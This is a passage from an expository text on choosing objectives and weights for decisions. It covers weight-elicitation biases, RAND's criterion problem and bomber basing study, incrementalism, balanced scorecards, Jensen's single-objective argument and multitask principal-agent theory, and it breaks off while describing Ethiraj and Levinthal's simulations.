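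An example adapted from Monat shows how this can change the recommended option. A car buyer gives price a weight of 70, and fuel economy, performance and style 10 each. The buyer is thinking of wide ranges of 8,000 dollars for price, 20 miles per gallon for fuel economy, and 10 points each for performance and style. One point of weight is therefore worth 8,000 ÷ 70, or about 114 dollars.

The choice is between an Accord at 16,100 dollars and a Cavalier at 15,900. The Accord gets 4 more miles per gallon and scores 3 points higher on both performance and style. These advantages are worth 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points of weight, or 914 dollars, so the buyer should be willing to pay the extra 200.

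Suppose a program now rescales each attribute so that the worse car gets 0 and the better car gets 1. The price range has shrunk to 200 dollars, and the weight on price should fall from 70 to about 18. The recommendation depends on how far the buyer adjusts it:

| Adjustment by the buyer | Weight on price | Implied value of the Accord's advantages | Recommended car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | $86 | Cavalier |
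| A third of the way | 53 | $180 | Cavalier |
| Full | 18 | $914 | Accord |

The buyer wants the same things throughout. A partial adjustment, of about the size that people typically make, still leads to the wrong car.

One remedy is to ask about swings, which are changes from an attribute's worst available level to its best. The analyst describes an option with every attribute at its worst level and asks which one the person would raise to its best level first. That swing gets 100, and the person rates the others against it. Another remedy is to ask for trade-offs directly, for example how much extra cost would cancel out a given gain in performance. Fischer (1995) compared both methods with asking people to rate how important each attribute is. On the same index, Monat reports values of 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swings and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs.

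Monat prefers importance ratings combined with a fixed scale that runs from the worst to the best value the person considers realistic. He tested this on 42 students and staff at his university, using three cars. Everyone's scores put the Accord first under his method, compared with 98 per cent under the swing method. The swing method also led 14 per cent to rank the Cavalier above a slightly better car that cost 100 dollars more. Monat counts this as a mistake, but someone might reasonably prefer to save the 100 dollars.

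About two-thirds of the participants found importance ratings easier. But the prices they called "very poor" ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and at the same weight, each dollar counts for less on a wider scale. The fixed scale therefore helps only if people had its range in mind when they gave the weight.

The nuclear waste managers answered trade-off questions, the type that did best in Fischer's comparison, but answers to these questions can also be biased. The analyst usually picks one attribute as a reference and asks how much of it the person would exchange for each of the others. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested 336 people on a choice of apartment with three attributes. The weights depended significantly on whether the reference was the most or the least important attribute. Asking both sets of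 questions and combining the answers reduced the bias.

### Choosing and matching

A trade-off question asks people to match two options by supplying the number that would make them equally good. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that when the same people choose between options, their choices are often inconsistent with the numbers they gave.

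One of their problems concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One programme would reduce the number to 500 and cost 55 million dollars. The other would reduce it to 570 and cost 12 million. When participants had to choose, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

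The safer programme saves 70 more lives for an extra 43 million dollars, or about 614,000 dollars per life. Most of the people who chose were apparently willing to pay that much to save a life, while nearly all of those who matched were not.

Tversky and colleagues argue that people tend to choose the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, which is also easy to justify. Matching draws more attention to the size of the differences. In a later experiment on health care, 1,348 participants, including experts, took the role of policy makers. They first expressed indifference between treatments that were better for health and treatments that cost less. If they had truly been indifferent, they should have chosen each kind about half of the time, but members of the public chose the treatment that was better for health in 92 per cent of cases, and experts did so in 84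 per cent.

An organisation that elicits its weights by matching may therefore get plans from its optimiser that its own managers would reject. They might set a value of 4 million dollars per death avoided, as the nuclear waste managers did, and still refuse the cheaper site when they see the deaths and the costs side by side. The experiments don't show whether the stated value or the refusal is right. The managers may be acting on a conviction that the formula missed, or they may be neglecting what the money could have done elsewhere.

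### What the inconsistencies may mean

The traditional explanation is that people have definite preferences and report them with error. An analyst can reduce random error by asking more questions and averaging the answers. For example, if single answers typically differ from the true weight by 12 points, the average of nine independent answers will typically differ from it by 4. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as a failure to adjust for the range. The analyst has to correct that error separately or ask in a better way.

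This explanation fits the forgotten objectives fairly well, since people recognised them at once and rated them highly. It fits choosing and matching less well, because the analyst can't correct either answer without knowing which is closer to the person's true preferences, and nobody has an independent measure of those preferences.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often work out their preferences while they answer. They draw on different considerations when asked about cost than when asked about lives, and neither answer necessarily reveals a trade-off rate they already had. The range of values on offer can affect what people buy as well as the weights they state. In one laboratory experiment, price increases that widened the range of prices led participants to buy more.

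If Slovic is right, whoever designs the questions partly shapes the objective, so an organisation can't treat elicitation as a neutral measurement. This would support Quade's suspicion that weights largely reflect the analyst's judgement. The organisation would do better to agree on a procedure before anyone knows which option that procedure favours, show people what their weights imply, and let them revise. The result is a considered decision about what to pursue, which may need revisiting when circumstances change.

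People do not construct all their preferences when asked, though. No wording is likely to make them want more road deaths at the same cost. They can have firm views about which direction is better and about extreme cases without having settled on an exact trade-off between lives and money.

A person may also have thought hard about two options and still have no ranking of them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann dropped the requirement that people can compare every pair of options. He kept the other main conditions for a utility function, with a suitable form of continuity, and showed that there is still a function that gives A a higher number than B whenever the person prefers A. However, a higher number no longer implies a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options that the person can't rank against each other.

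Suppose a board scores strategies on growth and on job security. It considers any weight on growth between 40 and 60 per cent reasonable, and has no grounds for narrowing this down:

| Strategy (growth, security) | Score if growth counts 40% | Score if growth counts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| P (8, 3) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| P-plus (9, 3) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Q (4, 7) | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The board prefers P-plus, an improved version of P, to P at every reasonable weight, but it can't rank either of them against Q. This isn't indifference, because if P and Q were exactly equal in value, the board would have to prefer P-plus to Q.

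The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two such options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, running from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in this series could make a comparable pair incomparable. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", which is a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal.

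Some philosophers, including John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness. On that view, terms like "more creative" have no precise boundary, and it may be indeterminate which of the two ranks higher. The experiments can't settle this dispute, partly because most elicitation methods require everyone to give a number. A questionnaire could instead accept a range of weights or the answer "I can't say". Some of the students who repeated the nuclear waste exercise could not name a maximum acceptable cost. An analyst who insists on a figure from such people will get one, but won't learn whether it means anything.

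Incomparability, parity and vagueness have similar consequences for an optimiser. If it used a single weight of 55 per cent on growth, it would select P-plus without showing that the board had not ruled out Q. A more faithful program would discard P, return P-plus and Q, and leave the choice to the board or to a rule the board had adopted for such cases.

The rule also has to account for earlier choices. Otherwise a program that reviews the strategy every year could switch from P-plus to Q, since the board doesn't prefer P-plus to Q, and a year later from Q to P. Each switch looks acceptable by itself, but the company ends up with P, which the board considers worse than P-plus. A program can avoid this by rejecting any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

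## Military planning at RAND and the choice of criterion

Before an analyst can ask for weights, someone has to decide what a good plan should achieve. Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, thought this was often the central difficulty in advising the military. RAND was a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Hitch and his colleagues used the term "criterion problem" for the problem of choosing a test to compare plans.

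### From bomber formations to whole air forces

*An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) describes a wartime problem with a plain criterion. Analysts had to recommend a formation for American bombers attacking targets deep in Germany, and they looked for the one that would lose the fewest aircraft while destroying a given set of targets. They could also have looked for the one that would destroy the most targets for a given number of aircraft lost. For attacks on the same scale, both tests pick the same formation, so the analysts didn't need to decide how many aircraft a target was worth.

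The problem was also small. The aircraft were B-17s, and their number, bombs and targets were fixed, as were the German defences. Hitch reckons that an analyst had at most sixteen cases to compare. After the war the Air Force wanted advice on which aircraft and missiles to develop for use up to fifteen years later, when none of these things would be fixed. Ten variables with two possible values each give 1,024 cases, and with four values each they give more than a million.

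Faster computers could help analysts handle many cases, but analysts would still need a criterion. Hitch's extreme example is choosing the best make-up of the Air Force from 1956 to 1966. The objective "win a war or deter one" is too vague to test a plan against. The best force for a nuclear war is not the best for small wars, and a force built around missiles might be right for 1966 but weak in 1960. Decision makers also differ in their values and in what they expect to happen. Hitch writes that in such cases the analyst can only report that different forces suit different purposes. He adds that generals and members of Congress face the same difficulty when they decide without analysts, although a clever speech may hide it.

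### Sub-optimisation

In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually took the first plausible objective function that came to mind. If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or left the compromise to a commander. He thought that using the wrong criterion meant answering the wrong question.

Sub-optimisation means finding the best plan for one part of an organisation by a criterion that may not serve the whole. Large organisations run this risk because they divide up their decisions, as the Royal Navy did when it designed a battleship. Hitch's colleague Roland McKean explains the danger in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), a lecture based on Hitch's article. He argues that a department should use the criterion that top managers would use if they examined its problem themselves. In practice,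 departments tend to count their own costs and overlook those that fall on others.

One of McKean's examples is a machinery firm whose delivery department has to get parts to customers within 48 hours. Suppose it can meet this target with its own trucks or by rail. If the parts go by truck, the firm's other goods no longer fill whole railway wagons and cost more to send. On the other hand, the sales department can advertise on the sides of the trucks. With invented figures, in thousands of dollars a month:

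| | Trucks | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery department's costs | 100 | 115 |
| Extra rail costs for other departments | 40 | 0 |
| Value of advertising on the trucks | −10 | 0 |
| **Net cost to the firm** | **130** | **115** |

The department would choose trucks and report a saving of 15, while the firm would lose 15.

Hitch describes a similar mistake in air defence. Certain interceptors, the fighters that attack incoming bombers, carried enough armament for a 50 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber they had intercepted, which looked good by the standards of the Second World War. RAND's analysts found that more armament would raise the chance by nearly half, while its weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by only about 5 per cent. Suppose that it costs 100 units to get an interceptor into position and 2 to arm it, and that doubling the armament raises the chance from 50 to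 75 per cent. The extra armament looks wasteful if only the cost of armament is counted, because that rises from 4 to 5.3 per bomber shot down, but the total cost per bomber shot down falls from 204 to 139.

Departments can sometimes take account of costs that fall elsewhere if they have to pay for them. McKean notes that the US Navy had begun to sell clothing and printing services to military units instead of providing them free. He expected this to work for clothing, since people who buy it from an allowance have a reason to look after it. If they also had to buy their rifles and grenades from the allowance, they might economise in ways the Department of Defense would not want.

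Adding constraints is another way to repair a bad criterion, but it may never be enough. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, considers naval escorts that protect merchant ships from submarines. If the criterion is to let as few submarines as possible through the screen of escorts, the best plan is to keep every ship in harbour. If the planner adds a constraint that the ships must sail, the best plan is probably a very dense screen. That leaves enough escorts for only a few convoys, so the planner needs another constraint. Hitch advises analysts to distrust any criterion that needs repeated patching to prevent absurd results. A criterion for screens has to reflect the purpose of the escorts, which is to get more war supplies across the ocean.

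It takes judgement to see which problems can be considered separately. Hitch thought the Air Force could decide separately whether to build larger bombers or refuel smaller ones in the air, because that choice had few important effects outside the bomber force. The choice between home and overseas bases affected alliances, foreign policy and other parts of the Air Force, so a criterion for the bomber force alone would miss too much.

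Hitch admitted in 1956 that analysts had no theory of how to choose the best criterion, though they often knew enough to tell good ones from very bad ones. This does not seem to have changed much. In *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, Watts examines historical cases and concludes that there is no known general method for choosing criteria and that the choice will remain partly subjective.

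### Objectives as means to other objectives

If criteria for small decisions should come from higher goals, those goals need examining too. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argues that there is no essential difference between means and ends, or between one level of goals and the next. Analysts can therefore help with high-level goals as well as low-level ones, and should not hope for an outside authority to settle the objectives for them.

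"One man's means is another man's objective", writes the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958). An engineering team's objective may be to build a radar that scans 70 degrees to each side. To the designers of the fighter that carries it, the radar is a means of shooting down bombers. To the Air Force, the fighter is a means of protecting its own bomber bases. If the wide scan proves difficult, a fighter that turns more tightly might manage with a narrower one, or ground-based missiles might protect the bases without a fighter.

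The engineers need a fixed objective to work to, but whoever set it should be ready to change it when its effect on the design becomes clear. Wohlstetter's example is a planned nuclear-powered bomber. A requirement might limit the crew's exposure to 0.2 roentgens of radiation an hour, which calls for a heavy shield, and each extra ton of shield adds much more than a ton to the aircraft. The limit is so low because crews are expected to fly often in peacetime. Once the Air Force works out how much weight this adds, it might prefer fewer training flights and a lighter shield, even though frequent training seems obviously desirable.

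This doesn't justify an organisation in dropping a goal just because it is inconvenient. In the bomber example, the hourly dose limit exists to keep each person's lifetime dose tolerable. That goal still stands after the revision, and it limits how far the hourly dose can rise. A revision is easier to defend when it serves a higher goal that people still accept.

### Where to base the bombers

RAND's *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing American bombers from 1956 to 1961. Most of the bombers would be B-47s, which could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Their home bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force had planned to move most of them to overseas bases when war broke out, though it was already revising this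 plan.

The analysts compared four broad systems:

- *Advanced overseas bases*: the bombers operate from bases near the Soviet Union during the war.
- *Intermediate overseas bases*: they operate from overseas bases further back.
- *Air refuelling*: they operate from the United States, and tanker aircraft refuel them in flight.
- *Ground refuelling*: they operate from the United States and land briefly at overseas bases to refuel.

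The main criterion was the lowest cost of destroying most of a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets in the first two months of a war. The bases closest to the targets were best if only distance was counted. Tankers were an expensive substitute for nearby bases. A B-47 force that relied on tankers cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200.

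Supply costs made overseas operation less attractive. Buying a wing of bombers and maintaining it in peacetime cost over 50 per cent more if the wing was to operate from overseas bases, while a refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to a wing's costs over three years. Ground refuelling therefore had an advantage even before the analysts considered an attack.

The attack made the difference much larger. Bases close to the targets were also close to Soviet bombers, and most were so near the sea that they would get little warning. Bombers that operated from these bases would stand there between missions, while those that landed only to refuel would spend two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory, and the enemy would not know which bases were in use. The bombers in the United States would be fairly safe if they had enough warning to take off. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated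 that an attack on the American bases with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if it came as a surprise, but less than 20 per cent if there was adequate warning.

The Air Force's earlier plan, which had the advantage of short flights, would have destroyed fewer targets than any of the other systems. The analysts then gave the advanced bases better defences and compared the four systems again:

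| System | Cost of reaching targets | Exposure on the ground | Result when the enemy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground refuelling | Moderate | Low | Cheapest |
| Advanced overseas bases | Low | High | Cheaper than air refuelling against 30 bombs, about equal against 120 |
| Air refuelling | Very high | Low | Much dearer than ground refuelling |
| Intermediate overseas bases | High | High | Worst overall |

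Moving the bases part of the way back combined the disadvantages of the other systems. It required more refuelling and still left the bombers outside the American warning network.

The analysts also reversed the criterion and asked how many targets each system could destroy on a fixed budget. Ground refuelling did even better by this test because it left the largest share of the budget for bombers, and each additional bomber achieved more once a force had enough to overwhelm the Soviet defences. The analysts could use either test for the wartime formations. In this comparison, the choice of test changed the size of the advantage but not which system came first.

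All the figures are calculations about a war that never happened, so nobody could check them against results. But the recommendation was less fragile than any single estimate. Nobody knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have or how many it would aim at the bomber force, but the performance of ground refuelling depended little on either number.

The choice of targets is a more serious limitation. The bomber force was also supposed to destroy Soviet airfields, slow an advance into western Europe and deter war. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged this and did not try to value one kind of target against another. They thought overseas bases would be better for attacks meant to slow an advancing army, because those attacks had to follow quickly changing needs. A planner who cared mainly about that task could have accepted every estimate and still wanted some of the bombers overseas.

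### Criteria that are too narrow or empty

In 1958, looking back on this kind of work, Wohlstetter described two ways of evading the criterion problem. One is to choose a criterion that is easy to measure but too narrow. For example, an analyst could look for the aircraft with the longest range, but that aircraft would probably have no military use. The analyst could then add minimum requirements for speed and altitude, or maximise speed and require a minimum range. Neither version gives the analyst a way to set the minimums or a reason to prefer it to the other.

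The analysts of air bases used some narrow criteria as intermediate steps. One was the number of bombers that would survive an attack while on the ground. By this test alone, Wohlstetter points out, the Air Force should take its bombers apart and bury them under concrete in the Antarctic. The bombers would be safe, "but so also would the enemy". Another was the number of targets destroyed, ignoring attacks on the bases, which favoured keeping bombers near the Soviet border. Such tests can weed out bad versions of similar systems, but the final criterion had to cover both how many bombers survived and the damage they could then do.

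The other evasion is a criterion so broad that nobody can apply it. For example, an analyst may propose to maximise expected performance over every possible war and every possible loss of an ally. That calculation needs a probability for each event, which nobody has.

Some choices need much less information. Wohlstetter discusses an invented example of Hitch's, in which one force depends on overseas bases and the other flies very long-range bombers from home:

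| Targets destroyed | Overseas bases available | Overseas bases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Force dependent on overseas bases | 100 | 20 |
| Long-range force | 50 | 50 |

If *p* is the probability of keeping the bases, the first force destroys 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) targets on average. This is more than 50 if *p* is above 0.375. An official who thinks the country is more likely than not to keep its bases can therefore tell that the first force has the higher average without knowing the exact probability.

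The average may still be the wrong criterion, because destroying only 20 targets could be a catastrophe. Choosing the force with the better worst case avoids that outcome, but gives up half of the targets in what may be the likelier situation. Hitch found no satisfactory general rule and preferred to look for a third option, such as bombers that normally use overseas bases but can refuel in the air from home if they lose them. A new option that does well in both situations can make it unnecessary to argue about the criterion.

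Deterrence was harder to include. In another of Wohlstetter's invented comparisons, a force based overseas destroys three-quarters of the Soviet bomber force if the United States strikes first, while a force based at home destroys only a quarter. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the overseas force loses three-quarters of its aircraft and can barely retaliate, while the home force does almost as much damage to Soviet cities as before. An optimiser whose model always assumed that the United States would strike first would choose the overseas force, which tempted the enemy most to attack. Wohlstetter concedes that RAND's reports usually mentioned deterrence in the preface and then left it out of the calculations.

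### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on ends

Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale, doubted that officials facing complex questions should try to settle their objectives first. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he defended a method he thought they already used. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and concentrate on the differences. Suppose two housing policies have much the same results, except that one builds a few more homes and the other disturbs fewer tenants. Officials need to decide only whether those extra homes are worth that extra disturbance. They don't need a general rate for trading homes against disturbance, and the rate might differ in another city anyway.

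People can also support the same policy for different reasons. Lindblom's example was a proposal to extend old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress could support to strengthen the federal welfare programme and conservatives to reduce union demands for private pensions. When people couldn't agree on ends, he regarded agreement on the policy as the practical test of whether it was good. He also favoured small steps because officials could learn from each one and correct mistakes. In support, he quoted Hitch, who had written in 1957 that analysts' special competence fell sharply with each higher level of decision they tried to advise on.

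A study of Chicago's public housing agency shows why an organisation might avoid stating its aims. The agency wanted to build as many homes as possible for people on low incomes without spreading racial segregation. These aims conflicted, and the commissioners never asked themselves exactly what they were trying to achieve. Banfield (1959) argues in *Ends and Means in Planning* that stating its aims on race would have destroyed the agency at once. An analyst who insisted on weighting the two aims might have ended the cooperation needed to build any homes.

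The same case also supports Lindblom's critics. The agency treated large slum-clearance projects as settled, although it could in principle have proposed rent subsidies or small developments for sale. Congress, the state legislature and the city council had each made decisions that led towards the projects, without coordinating them. Banfield reports that the choice of sites depended largely on whether the local alderman would support a project. Agreement among the people who had a say therefore did not show that the policy was good for the tenants.

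In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror made the general objection that small changes are adequate only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and available means stay much the same. Otherwise, he thought, Lindblom's argument would encourage inertia. In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni added that decisions reached by bargaining tend to reflect the interests of the most powerful groups. Lindblom replied in 1979 that a quick series of small steps can change more than a rare large one. His reply answers the objection about inertia better than the one about power, since a group with no place in the bargaining may lose at every step.

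The air base study fits neither side neatly. It recommended a fairly small change, because ground refuelling could use most of the overseas sites the Air Force had already chosen. But the analysts needed a broad criterion to see why the change mattered. Soviet atomic bombs had made wartime experience with overseas bases a poor guide, which is the kind of break in continuity that Dror had in mind. The Air Force also could not have relied on correcting its mistakes as it went along, because it might have had no clear sign that its bombers were in the wrong place until they were destroyed.

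## One objective or several for a firm

Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, points out that no single measure gives a complete picture of an organisation's performance, and that people sacrifice whatever their company doesn't measure to improve what it does measure. Profit is therefore an incomplete criterion, even though a company can count it every quarter, while an air force has to prepare for a war that may never come. Several measures give a fuller picture but are hard to combine into one verdict, and Meyer came across one company that listed 90 top-level measures.

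### A bank's scorecard

In 1992 Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures for managers to watch together. The idea makes sense because profitability, market share and customer satisfaction are only weakly correlated across firms. If they rose and fell together, one of them would be enough. But a company that uses a scorecard to set pay has to combine these results into a single amount. Meyer warns that people will game the formula if the company uses one. If it relies on superiors' judgement instead, people won't understand how their pay relates to their results.

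In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied a large retail bank, which they called Global Financial Services, that had tried both one objective and several. From 1993 to 1995 the bank used a formula to set its branch managers' bonuses. It then adopted a scorecard with six groups of measures: financial results, strategy, customers, control, people and standards. Each quarter a superior rated the manager as below par, par or above par in each group, then gave an overall rating that determined the bonus. The bank set no weights for combining the six ratings.

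The researchers inferred the weights from past decisions, as Stewart and colleagues did with the old lists for donor lungs. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, they found that superiors gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones, which undid much of the intended balance. Superiors also gave more weight to measures that had a target, but they gave non-financial measures that predicted later financial results no more weight than those that didn't. They ignored some measures on the scorecard, considered things that weren't on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next.

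Branch managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based only on revenue. The study shows that the bonus decisions followed no stable objective, so anyone inferring the bank's goals from them would have got different answers in different quarters. It doesn't show that the revenue formula was better for the bank.

Evidence from other companies is mixed. Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a distribution firm that introduced scorecard bonuses in every branch of one division but not in another. The bonuses had some effect on performance, and branches with experienced managers responded better. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms using a broader set of measures than similar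 firms had higher stock market returns, although successful firms may have more money to spend on measurement. They found almost no association between using a balanced scorecard itself and economic performance. Albertsen and Lueg (2014) reviewed the research on scorecards and pay and consider the scorecard's relevance unproven.

Kaplan later described a use for the scorecard that doesn't require fixed weights. He and Gibbons argued in 2015 that companies can create formal measures to inform managers' judgement without putting them into a pay formula. This may well improve discussion, but it leaves the weighting to each manager, which is what the bank's staff had complained about.

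### Goals as bargains and constraints

The bank's superiors were not necessarily careless, because a firm may have no agreed weights for them to apply. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe a firm as a coalition of people with different interests. Sales staff may want full warehouses to promise quick delivery, production managers may want long, steady runs, and the finance department may want low stocks. The firm's goals result from bargaining among these groups and may be inconsistent.

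Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, summarise how such a firm keeps operating. It gives different decisions to different departments, so each can pursue its own goal. It attends to conflicting goals one after another, for example by building up stocks this year and cutting them the next. It also uses its slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs, to keep groups content when they don't get their way. The firm can do all this without anyone saying how much one goal is worth in terms of another.

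Herbert Simon argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that an acceptable plan usually has to meet a whole set of requirements. He thought the choice of which one to call the goal was largely arbitrary, and that it was often clearer to treat the whole set as the organisation's goal.

Suppose a firm wants a profit of at least 8 million dollars and at least 900 jobs, and has four plans:

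| Plan | Profit ($m) | Jobs | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 850 | No |
| B | 10 | 920 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 1,000 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 1,100 | No |

Managers who only want an acceptable plan can take B or C, whichever they find first. An optimiser needs more instruction. *On Multiple Goals in Managerial Decision Making Systems* (Kræmer, 1972) describes the usual way to fit several goals into a mathematical program, which is to optimise one and turn the others into constraints. The choice of which goal to optimise makes little difference to the managers, but it determines the program's result. The program selects B if the firm maximises profit and requires 900 jobs, and C if the firm maximises jobs and requires 8 million in profit.

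### Jensen's case for a single objective

The economist Michael Jensen thought that a firm should not have several unranked goals. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), in a passage that Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, he wrote that it is "logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension", unless the measures always rank plans in the same order. A manager told to maximise current profits, market share and future growth therefore has no reasoned way to choose when one plan is better for profits and another for market share.

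Jensen's solution was to maximise the long-run market value of the whole firm, including its debt and other financial claims as well as its shares. Under this rule, the firm should spend another dollar on its other stakeholders, such as workers, customers or neighbours, as long as this adds more than a dollar to its long-run value. For example, it should fund a training scheme that costs 2 million if the scheme brings in 3 million over time.

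He directed the argument at stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should consider the interests of everyone the firm affects. Without trade-off rates, he said, managers could justify almost any decision as serving somebody, and nobody could hold them to account. He regarded the balanced scorecard as the managerial counterpart of stakeholder theory. The complaints at the bank fit his warning well.

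The logical part of the argument shows that a maximising manager needs a single ranking of plans, but not which one. A formula that added 50,000 dollars to profit for each job would also rank every plan, and the lung score combines nine attributes. To defend firm value in particular, Jensen relied on the economic claim that society gets the most from its resources when every firm maximises its value, provided there are no monopolies and firms don't impose harms such as pollution on others without paying. Where those conditions fail, he looked to governments to correct the problem.

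Even a firm that accepts long-run value as its objective can't apply it directly. That value depends on future cash flows, which nobody can observe, so Meyer calls every available measure second best. A salesperson can't work out how much one call to a new customer will add to the firm's value, and a chemist can't work out how much one more molecule will add. Ethiraj and Levinthal note that firms therefore give such people intermediate targets, such as a number of calls or patents. The firm then has several goals again at its lower levels, along with the risk of sub-optimisation that worried Hitch at RAND.

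### Replies to Jensen

Some stakeholder theorists reject the idea that other people's interests matter only as a means to firm value. Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston argued in 1995 that the interests of all stakeholders have intrinsic value. On that view, a firm may owe something to a long-serving worker or a polluted village even if meeting that obligation adds nothing to the share price. This is a serious objection to Jensen's choice of objective, but it doesn't give the manager a trade-off rate.

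Edward Freeman, Andrew Wicks and Bidhan Parmar replied in 2004 to a similar argument for shareholder value. They emphasised that stakeholders have joint interests, and that managers create value by finding arrangements that work for customers, employees, suppliers and investors together. Where such an arrangement exists, managers may not need to decide how much weight to give each group. But once a firm has only efficient options left, one group can gain only if another loses, and managers again face Jensen's question of how to make that trade-off.

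In 1970 Milton Friedman argued that a company should concentrate on making money and leave its shareholders to spend it on good causes if they wish. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenged this view from the shareholders' side in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argue that many shareholders care about more than money, and that Friedman's approach works only if shareholders can do the good as cheaply as the company can.

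Suppose a factory can save 5 million dollars by dumping waste in a river. Cleaning the river afterwards would cost 20 million, and the shareholders would together pay up to 8 million to have it clean. They would rather the factory gave up the savings, but once the waste is in the river they won't pay 20 million to remove it. A firm that maximised its market value would pollute, and its shareholders would be worse off by their own standards.

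Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such policies. This makes shareholders responsible for the objective, but they may disagree, and majority votes can cycle, as in the example of Anna, Ben and Carla. People who live by the river but own no shares would have no vote. Hart and Zingales's argument weakens Jensen's case for maximising market value more than his case for a single objective, because shareholder welfare is still one objective if it can be determined.

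### When strong rewards do harm

A firm may have settled its objective but be unable to measure all of it. Economists call someone who delegates a decision the principal, and the person who makes it for them the agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how a principal should reward an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging pupils' curiosity.

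The following numbers are invented. A branch manager on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week selling and 20 hours on customer service. The bank can measure sales but not service. A commission on sales makes the manager work longer, but also takes time from service, at a rate of one hour lost for every two extra hours of selling. An hour of selling is worth 100 dollars to the bank:

| Commission | Hours selling | Hours on service | Value if an hour of service is worth $100 | Value if it is worth $300 |
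|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $4,000 | **$8,000** |
| Modest | 28 | 16 | $4,400 | $7,600 |
| Strong | 40 | 10 | **$5,000** | $7,000 |

These totals leave out the commission and the burden of longer hours. If an hour of service is worth more than twice as much as an hour of selling, every increase in the commission does harm, even though the manager works harder and sells more.

A simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model includes those costs. If nobody can measure service at all, the best commission for an hour's worth of sales is

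*b* = (*v*₁ − *sv*₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²/*g*).

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of an hour of selling and an hour of service, and *s* is the amount of service lost for each extra hour of selling. The denominator, which allows for risk, grows with the manager's dislike of risk, *r*, and with the random variation in measured sales, *σ*², and shrinks with *g*, the number of extra selling hours that each dollar of commission brings. If the manager doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1, and the best commission is 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 dollars in the first case and 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −50 dollars in the second. A negative commission would mean fining people for making sales, which would be odd, so in practice the bank should pay a fixed salary.

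The result holds only if the tasks compete for the agent's time. If good service also led to more sales, a reward for sales could encourage both. By this reasoning, the revenue formula that the bank adopted after its scorecard looks risky, but it may have changed less than it seems, since superiors had already been favouring financial results.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another person the rest, for a salary. Ethiraj and Levinthal object that a single decision often affects several goals. A salesperson may have a product that meets most of a customer's needs now and a better one coming in six months. Selling now helps this year's sales but may disappoint the customer later, while waiting may lose the customer to a competitor. The firm can't split that decision between one person responsible for sales and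 another responsible for customer satisfaction.

### Simulated firms with too many goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal used computer simulations to see what happens when every decision affects every goal. Their firm makes 24 decisions, each with two options. Each option contributes a random number between 0 and 1 to each goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions. In each period, the firm tries changing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal gets worse. They ran each simulation for 250 periods and repeated it 250 times.

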